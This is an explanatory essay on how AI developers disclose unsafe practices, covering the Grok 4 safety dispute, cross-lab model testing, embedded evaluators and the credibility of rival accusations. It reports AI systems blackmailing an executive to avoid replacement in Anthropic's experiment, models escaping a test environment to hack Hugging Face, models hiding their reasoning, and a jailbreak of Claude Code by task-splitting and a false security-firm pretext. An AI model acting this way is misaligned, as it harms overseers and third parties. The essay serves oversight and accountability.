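# How AI developers disclose unsafe practices, and what disclosure does to regulation and reputation

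## What does it mean for an AI developer to disclose unsafe practices?

Disclosing an unsafe practice in artificial intelligence means telling someone who did not already know that an AI system, or the way a company builds, tests or uses one, puts people at risk. The discloser is the person or organisation that makes the practice known, and the target is the one responsible for it. Most cases concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Laws define these developers by computing power and sometimes by revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and puts further duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

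Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers usually publish with their most powerful models. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the gap in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

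The rival's safety team could make at least three charges: that the new model is dangerous, that the developer was careless in testing and releasing it, or that the developer broke a promise to publish. These charges need different evidence, though people tend to confuse them. An empty web page is good evidence only that the developer broke its promise.

### What each charge needs

Showing that a model is dangerous requires testing which harmful tasks it completes, how often, and with which safeguards switched on, then comparing the results with what people could already do without it. Outsiders can do this once they have access to the model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model was released. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits (CAISI, 2026).

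The tests also have to be of the model in question. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with strong cyber skills would speed up attacks, and he linked to the launch page of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, but it relied on tests of a different open-weight model, Kimi K3, which US and UK government testers had found never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and reported 50 complete exploits in 410 runs, against 56 for its own Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares, so it had an interest in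 the result. CAISI, which has no products to sell, had reached a similar conclusion in late September. Z.ai had delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

Carelessness is harder to show from outside, because a company can test badly and be lucky, or test well and still miss something. The evidence is in test plans, logs, internal warnings and the set-up of the test machines, and the developer holds nearly all of it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging such carelessness. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).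 He also alleges that the company misled the public, which needs separate proof. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said that it was building more isolated test environments.

The break-in makes the allegation of carelessness plausible, but it does not show what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The state needs documents to establish that. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records one way to get them, an investigative subpoena, which a rival company ordinarily cannot issue.

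To show that a company broke a promise, a critic needs the text of the promise and proof that the company did otherwise, and both are often public. In July 2023, Google and several other companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on major new models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Google made similar commitments in a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

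It matters which commitments each developer signed. xAI did not join the White House pledge but did sign in Seoul, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), which covered critics' attacks on the company over Grok 4. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had run tests on dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

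The obvious defence for a company accused of breaking a disclosure promise is that the promise did not cover the model in question. The White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a spokesperson explained that it "is not a frontier model" (quoted in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*). The Seoul text also exempts companies from publishing information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

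### System cards and safety frameworks

The system card grew out of the model card, a short document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed to accompany any trained model, describing its intended use and the data used to evaluate it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces how these documents expanded as developers began to make public claims in them about dangerous capabilities.

A system card describes one model at or near its release. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply if the tests find a given level of ability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework every year. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting,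 and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. Where such a law applies, a developer that has no framework may be breaking the law as well as a promise.

A published system card can still mislead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, found that more companies were evaluating frontier risks than before, but that the range of risks was narrow and the outside reviewers were not really independent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a more specific complaint that Anthropic's card overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims and understated how much some safety results had worsened. It adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. These disputes depend on technical judgement, and readers can't settle them without the underlying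 data.

It is much easier to check whether a document exists at all, and an accused developer can quickly refute the charge by producing it. Researchers can also count how often documents are missing. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It counted only specific results for a named model, on matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, and excluded general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that 31 releases (3.6%) had a published result by that standard, and nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so the count can't show that Chinese developers publish less.

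The disclosure gap also does not show that the companies ran no tests. SemiAnalysis made this point itself, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), and warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because they name and count versions differently. DeepSeek states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests.

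Even when a system card really is missing, the explanation can be partly innocent. In March 2026, Mahajan and a colleague accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). OpenAI had published one only for a sister model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reader then pointed them to OpenAI's documents on earlier Pro models, which suggest that "Pro" is probably the ordinary model using more computation per question and some software to pick the best answer. If so, the tests of the ordinary model largely apply to Pro too.

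The two authors corrected the post but kept their recommendation that outsiders run tests of their own, and I think reasonably so.

OpenAI ran separate biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because the extra computation could raise its scores. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Who can see what

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that people outside a developer are poorly placed to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles. They asked for more "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They also wanted developers to be able to tell whether their competitors follow best practice or cut corners.

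*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas". Among the subjects it says the public lacks information about are the sources of training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Internal use is especially hard to observe, because a company can run a model for months before any customer uses it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think developers have often not put safeguards on the models they use in-house.

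A rival can learn about a developer's practices in a few ways. It can test a released model, but if the model is closed, it can do so only through access that the developer sells and can change or withdraw. Open weights allow closer study but also make tampering easier, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes. A rival can also compare public documents with the developer's earlier promises. It can examine attacks on its own systems. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could inspect its own servers but not OpenAI's test environment. A rival also hires people from other developers, who may lawfully share some of what they know but must keep the rest confidential.

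### Who discloses, and to whom

In self-disclosure, a developer publishes information about its own unsafe practice or incident. The developer knows the facts better than anyone, but it also chooses which ones to publish. Anthropic reported in 2026 that three of its Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that an older model sometimes continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet. In the same account, Anthropic said that no model deliberately tried to escape its test environment. Readers must rely on the company for both the damaging admission and the reassurance, but the admission is easier to believe because Anthropic had little reason to invent it.

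Rival disclosure is when a developer publicizes a competitor's unsafe practice, as with Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. A developer can also disclose something about a government, for instance that officials have pressed the developer to remove a safeguard. That government may be both the developer's customer and its regulator.

Whistleblowing comes from inside the organisation responsible, so it can reveal facts that rivals can't see. The law protects some whistleblowers. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that neither company had released. Some of those models had hidden how they reached their answers, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow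 releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The sources' anonymity protects them but keeps readers from judging how much each one could have known.

These disclosers can choose among several audiences. The target can fix the problem fastest but can also bury it. Other developers can check whether they have the same fault. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties. Investors can sell their shares. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price on the morning of the Axios report, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall. The public can press for action as customers and through elected representatives. After the same report, Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the American people.

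Different audiences need different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of training runs and planned applications only to governments, but share test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards with independent experts and other developers as well. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. Otherwise, a company could learn from others' reports without disclosing anything itself.

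### Who pays and who gains

Kolt and colleagues also noted that a developer that reports on itself risks leaking commercially valuable information, damaging its reputation, and incurring legal liability, while its competitors may stay silent and avoid all three. They added that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. A true disclosure mostly benefits people other than the developer.

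A little algebra helps here. Let *g* be what a discloser gains when its audience believes it, *c* what the disclosure costs it, and *B* the benefit to everyone else if the charge is true. A discloser that considers only its own interest will publish when

*g* > *c*.

*B* does not appear, so a self-interested company will keep quiet about many dangers the public would want to know about. When a company discloses its own unsafe practices, *g* may well be negative.

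The truth of the charge does not appear either. A rival that wins customers from the target wins them whether the accusation is true or merely believed. Let *q* be the probability that someone later exposes a false charge, and *p* the penalty that the accuser then suffers in lost credibility or legal damages. A false charge pays when

*g* > *c* + *qp*.

People who work on safety have motives besides *g*, but their audience knows who employs them and can't observe those motives. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* that he had hesitated to criticise Grok's safety "since I work at a competitor".

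*q* depends heavily on the kind of accusation. If a company falsely claims that a rival has published no system card, someone will quickly post a link to the card. But if it falsely claims that the rival skipped its internal tests, *q* may stay low for years, because the rival holds the evidence and outsiders would find its denial as hard to check as the accusation.

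## What have developers published about each other's safety, and what followed?

In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its new model, Grok 4, without a system card. They also doubted that xAI had done much safety testing.

On 8 July, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a few lines in the bot's standing instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduced. They included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Musk said the bot had been "too eager to please". He and his team did not mention the episode during the hour-long demonstration that launched Grok 4, according to Axios' *xAI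 debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

When users asked the new model, Grok 4, what it thought about a political subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found a meme about the earlier episode and called itself "MechaHitler" again. Nolan reported that xAI admitted both problems, changed the model's instructions and posted the changes online.

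Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, criticised xAI in a post on Tuesday 15 July. He wrote that he had hesitated because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers, but "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*, Barak objected to the missing system card and to xAI's new "companion" characters, which he thought amplified users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* reports that he also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He said it was "unclear" whether xAI had done any safety training.

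Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document their findings, while xAI did not.

That last sentence combines two claims. xAI had not publicly documented its findings, but Marks couldn't know whether it had assessed the model. In another post he kept to what his evidence supported, asking which evaluations xAI had run and "whether they were done properly".

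Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented when TechCrunch asked them about the criticism, which two employees had made under their own names.

### What xAI published afterwards

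xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, and a new safety framework in August. Both documents carry the date 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch and five after Barak's post.

In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API (the interface xAI sells to software developers) and 71% in the web version, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, and instructions telling the model to refuse to help with serious crimes. With these in place, Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, and at most 1% when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It did worse on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful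 multi-step tasks, complying with 14% of them.

The card gave readers much of what Barak had asked for, but it did not settle the dispute between Marks and Hendrycks. xAI reported results for the versions "now available" in August and did not date the tests, so readers could not tell from the card whether the company had tested thoroughly before 9 July or had started only after reading the criticism.

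Outside testing suggests that the safeguards were weak in July and still weak when the card came out. A critic who writes the AI Lab Watch blog argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. The critic found that about a week after xAI published the card, the model still complied with a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin. A week later, the model refused. The critic guessed that xAI's test set consisted of requests that openly announced a wish to do harm, all of which a model could refuse while still answering a plain question about sarin. In the card, xAI described the set as queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit offences, which supports this guess.

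The critic also noticed that xAI had edited the card without announcing it. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as having tested Grok 4's hacking ability. Within two days xAI had removed the name but kept the claim that "third-party testing" showed the model to be weaker than a human professional. There may be an innocent reason for the edit, but it left readers unable to ask the tester about the claim.

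The framework is easier to judge because xAI had published a draft in February. In it, xAI (2025) gave example limits for several benchmarks and wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's performance stayed within the limits xAI finally chose. The table compares the example limits with Grok 4's scores through the API.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the August framework |
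| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | 60% | None |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 87% | None |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in lab protocols | 20% | 47% | None |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | None |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 79% | None |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% | 50% |

Grok 4 met only one of these six limits, and that was the one xAI kept. But the limits were examples and were never binding, and the draft applied to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI also ran the biology and cyber tests with safeguards removed, and the draft did not make clear whether its limits applied with safeguards on or off. In the final framework, xAI (2025) added a different kind of limit, which says a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

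A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded the framework's MASK limit. MASK puts a model in a role where lying would help, then asks the same question neutrally and compares the answers. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because people would use the model mainly for coding. The critic replied that the framework made no such exception.

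Nobody could have made that complaint in July, because xAI had not yet set a final limit. Publishing one allowed an outsider to show from two of xAI's own documents that the company had broken its promise. A company that cares only about its reputation might therefore decide to promise less.

### Did the criticism cause it?

xAI published the documents after the criticism, but it had other reasons to do so. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a safety framework, and its first draft, dated 10 February 2025, promised an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025). Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had pointed out the missed deadline. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the August framework as six months late, counting from the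 Seoul deadline.

European law is another possible explanation. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 31 July, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with those rules (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only that chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Grok 4 card also mentions customers in the EU.

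Each explanation accounts for part of what happened. The old promises explain why xAI owed the public a framework, but not why it published one in August, since it had let the May deadline pass despite the watchdog's complaint. The EU code explains the timing better, but it puts less pressure on xAI to publish a card, because reports on individual models under the code go to the EU's AI Office. The legal threat was also distant, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

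The card is the document Barak and Marks said was missing, and xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without one. A week of bad publicity probably contributed to the change, but the two researchers were only part of that publicity. Journalists were also asking about the missing card, an anonymous tester had posted about Grok's weak guardrails, and the Hitler posts had made Grok's safety a news story before either researcher wrote about it. The dates are consistent with rivals' criticism having hastened the card's publication, but they can't separate the effect of that criticism from that of the other publicity, and no account from inside xAI does so either.

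xAI has kept publishing. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August 2026. Here the law is the stronger explanation. In a framework dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the state's transparency law. In the version effective 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU could begin enforcement, xAI (2026) adopted terms from the EU code. Criticism may have helped to produce the first card, but a post on X from July 2025 does not explain a framework timed to a statute.

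### Taking the complaint to investors

By 2026 xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped to raise up to $75 billion. WIRED reported that a group of non-profits and former OpenAI employees told prospective investors in a letter that xAI's safety record carried "unpriced risks". Steven Adler, who co-wrote the letter, had criticised xAI in TechCrunch the previous July. He had led safety teams at OpenAI before leaving in 2024. He and Page Hedley, an OpenAI policy adviser who left in 2019, had since founded Guidelight AI Standards, which aims to hold developers to common safety benchmarks.

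Hedley argued in the letter that Grok's safety failures were a financial problem because they put SpaceX at more risk of regulation and lawsuits than other AI developers. Grok had brought up "white genocide" unprompted in its replies and had generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children. At least 37 US attorneys general had written to demand protections. The letter also cited a Washington Post report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January.

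Some of the complaints had changed since 2025. xAI now had a framework, so the authors complained that it lacked detail, for instance on preventing cyberattacks. On that subject, the August 2025 framework did rely on xAI's basic policy of refusing criminal requests. The authors also asked SpaceX whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan. The request was reasonable because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI.

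The letter also credited xAI with expanding an agreement that let the US government test its models before release, and said that the company's record had not "foreclosed a better future". SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED, whose report came too early to show whether any investor changed course. The demand for disclosure didn't depend on investors' reactions, because a company selling shares has to tell buyers about material risks, and the letter listed possible ones for SpaceX's lawyers to consider.

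### Testing each other's models

Everything outsiders knew about Grok 4 in July 2025 came from using it. Developers can study each other's models the same way, but more systematically, with or without permission.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests, with permission, on models the other already sold. They published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's, gave in to jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed against their operators. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and the ability to undermine oversight. Both worked through the API, and each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards, such as filters, that would have blocked the tests.

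Each company's models did better on some tests and worse on others. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined far less often but made up more answers. The Claude models followed the developer's instructions well but were more vulnerable to some jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models on most of its tests. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated with simulated requests for help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks much more readily than Claude did.

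The two companies warned against treating the scores as a ranking. Each had designed its tests around its own models and knew better how to get good performance from them. The scenarios were also artificial. A model that declines 70% of hard factual questions may seem cautious or useless, depending on what the user needs. The exercise covered only models already on sale, and Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out.

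Consent let the testers study the models with their filters relaxed, so they could see how the model itself behaved, whereas an ordinary customer sees the model and its filters together. Consent also protected the testers' access. In late July, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's wider use of Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Each company had also agreed to let a competitor publish bad news about it, which made the news harder to dismiss as an attack.

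But requiring consent also let each company limit what the other could examine. Neither gave the other access to its unreleased models or its records. Either could have declined to take part, and a developer with a badly behaved model has the most reason to decline.

Developers can avoid that problem by testing each other's models without an agreement. Anthropic did this in an experiment on 16 models from several developers, which it published in June 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. As Nolan noted, Anthropic had designed the experiment to leave the models few other options, so these percentages don't predict what the models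 would do in an ordinary office.

Anthropic's own model tied for the worst score, so it is hard to read the study as an advertisement. Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 2026 also didn't need the developer's agreement, but there the alarming result concerned a competitor's open-weight model, and readers had good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. In both studies Anthropic chose the scenarios and the scoring, and a developer that had no part in the work may find out about a mistake only after the main result is public.

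In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies, which had tested each other's models in 2025, had come close to a new agreement. New tests would reveal more if they covered models before release and if each company could publish findings that the other disliked. The 2025 tests would not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because it involved models running inside OpenAI's own test environment.

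### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside a developer and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Neely, a technology governance adviser, summarises the terms in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). Six METR staff had joined by then. They have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

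METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic says it wants several evaluators to have this level of access over time. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, already reviews the biosecurity chapter of Anthropic's risk reports.

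Neely's main reservation is that Anthropic still decides what falls into the redaction categories. METR's right to object only partly limits that power, because if METR calls a redaction unjustified, readers will learn of the disagreement but not what the missing passage contained. METR also works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's permission, and an evaluator that wants to stay may be tempted to soften its findings. Outsiders will have something to judge once the first assessments are published.

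OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it was bringing in outside researchers to evaluate its models' safety independently, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models deceive their operators. California filed its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in the same day, according to TheWrap, and OpenAI disputes the state's allegations. The shared date does not show that the suit prompted the announcement, since arranging the evaluations would take longer than a day. But OpenAI was already under pressure over the break-in, and Greg Brockman said that it had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. TheWrap does not mention whether METR and Apollo may publish without OpenAI's approval. If they may not, their work would be closer to consulting.

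Embedded evaluators with enough access can establish facts that a rival can only guess at. In the Grok 4 dispute, someone with access to xAI's test records could have checked which evaluations the company ran before 9 July, on which version of the model, and whether anyone delayed or changed the release because of the results. That would have shown whether Marks or Hendrycks was right. At OpenAI, evaluators could check how well the test machines were isolated before July 2026 and whether staff had reported weaknesses. They could also see which unreleased models employees use, and compare a draft system card with the full results to find what the company left out.

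An evaluator with no product to sell can have that kind of access, but a competitor can't, because it could use the same records to copy its rival's work. If OpenAI grants METR the same access that Anthropic has granted, METR will be able to compare the two companies from the inside, which neither company can do. METR would still owe both companies confidentiality, so it may learn more from the comparison than it can publish.

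At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Anthropic's safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied. He blamed a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for shared safety standards and more openness between competitors.

Altman had an interest in the answer. Anthropic was due to begin trading on the stock market the next day, while OpenAI had ruled out going public that year, citing safety. By saying that he did not know whether a rival was safe, Altman could worry investors without accusing the rival of anything. In the earlier algebra, *q* was close to zero, because nobody could show that he did know.

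Altman was probably still telling the truth. OpenAI had tested Claude in 2025 with Anthropic's help, and OpenAI's staff can read everything Anthropic publishes, but Altman would not learn from either what Anthropic was doing with the models it had not yet released.

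## Why are some accusations believed and others dismissed?

When Samuel Marks and Dan Hendrycks disagreed about Grok 4's safety testing, each had ties to a developer and neither produced a test record. In such disputes, it is more useful to ask how likely the accuser would have been to say the same thing if it were untrue than to ask who stands to gain, as many people do.

An accusation is evidence only if the accuser is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If a critic would attack a rival whatever the facts, the attack gives the audience no evidence of wrongdoing. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating how much an accusation, or any other evidence, should change a belief.

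Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer skipped its safety tests, and then a rival accuses it of doing so. The rival would have made the accusation with probability 0.9 if it were true. But the rival has customers to win, so it would have made it with probability 0.6 even if it were false. The reader's new belief should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

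Suppose the reader instead sees something checkable, such as an internal test schedule with the safety tests crossed out. Such a document has a 0.8 probability of existing if the charge is true and 0.05 if it is false. The same calculation puts the probability that the charge is true at 0.24 / 0.275, or about 87%. The table adds two more cases.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the charge is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards (from 30%) |
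| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival makes the accusation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The same rival stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Someone who would lose by speaking makes the accusation | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% |
| A checkable document turns up | 0.8 | 0.05 | 87% |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. That ratio is 1.5 for the rival's accusation and 16 for the document. The rival's silence would have been more informative than its accusation, because a rival this eager to attack rarely stays quiet when it has a true charge to make. People who would lose by speaking seldom accuse anyone, but when they do, the accusation is almost as strong as the document.

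These numbers are invented, and nobody reading a real accusation knows the true ones. But as the example illustrates, it helps to look for anything that would make a false accusation less likely without making a true one much less likely.

### What should make an accusation believable

Checkable evidence is the most direct way to make an accusation believable. Publishing the prompts, the model version and the raw outputs makes a false charge easier to expose (*q* in the earlier algebra), so a dishonest accuser would rather not publish them.

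People are also more likely to believe someone who gives something up to speak out. When Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026, he said that his team's chips would speed up AI progress, which he already thought was too fast. thezvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that resignations like his count against the theory that warnings about AI are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread them would not make its employees leave to speak. Resigning is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a sincere person can still misjudge the danger.

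When every accuser stands to gain from the accusation, each independent confirmation adds only a little evidence. It would take seven rivals like the one in the table, each judging separately, to shift a reader's belief as much as the single document does. They have to judge separately because a rival whose only source is another rival's post adds no new evidence.

An accusation is easier to believe when the accuser has a record of accuracy, because the audience can use that record to estimate how often the accuser makes false charges. It also helps if the charge is specific. "Released without a system card" is true of only some developers, whereas a critic can call almost any developer "reckless". Accusers are also more credible when they apply the same standard to themselves, as Anthropic did when it included Claude in its blackmail experiment.

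### Experiments on speaking against one's interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) tested whether audiences take a speaker's interest into account. People read a newspaper interview about how powerful and how strict the courts should be. The speaker was either a convicted criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official, and each argued for stricter courts in one version and more lenient ones in another.

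When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, opinion moved slightly against him, but when he argued for stricter ones, he was about as persuasive as the official making the same case. This fits the calculation, because a criminal would ask for lenient courts whether or not they were a good idea, but would be unlikely to ask for strict ones unless he meant it.

*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) reports a similar result with a politician. Before reading his speech in favour of protecting the environment, students learned things about him or his audience that made the speech either predictable or surprising. When the speech was surprising, it changed more minds and the students thought the speaker less biased.

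People also seem to read more carefully when they are surprised. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual versus Group Interest Violation*, found that readers paid closer attention to the quality of the arguments when a speaker went against his own interest or his group's. This closer attention helps people who disclose unsafe practices if their evidence is good, but hurts them if it isn't.

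Readers in these experiments saw a short text and could easily tell what the speaker stood to gain, but it is often hard to tell what an AI company stands to gain. Anthropic's admission that Claude resorted to blackmail in testing looks like a statement against interest. But Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* describes such admissions as "reputational alchemy", on the grounds that a frightening model sounds powerful and the company can then sell the solution. If so, a company may gain from confessing, and the audience should give the confession less credit.

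### The espionage report of November 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2025, could be read either way. The company said that in mid-September it had caught a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

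According to Anthropic, the attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then explored networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

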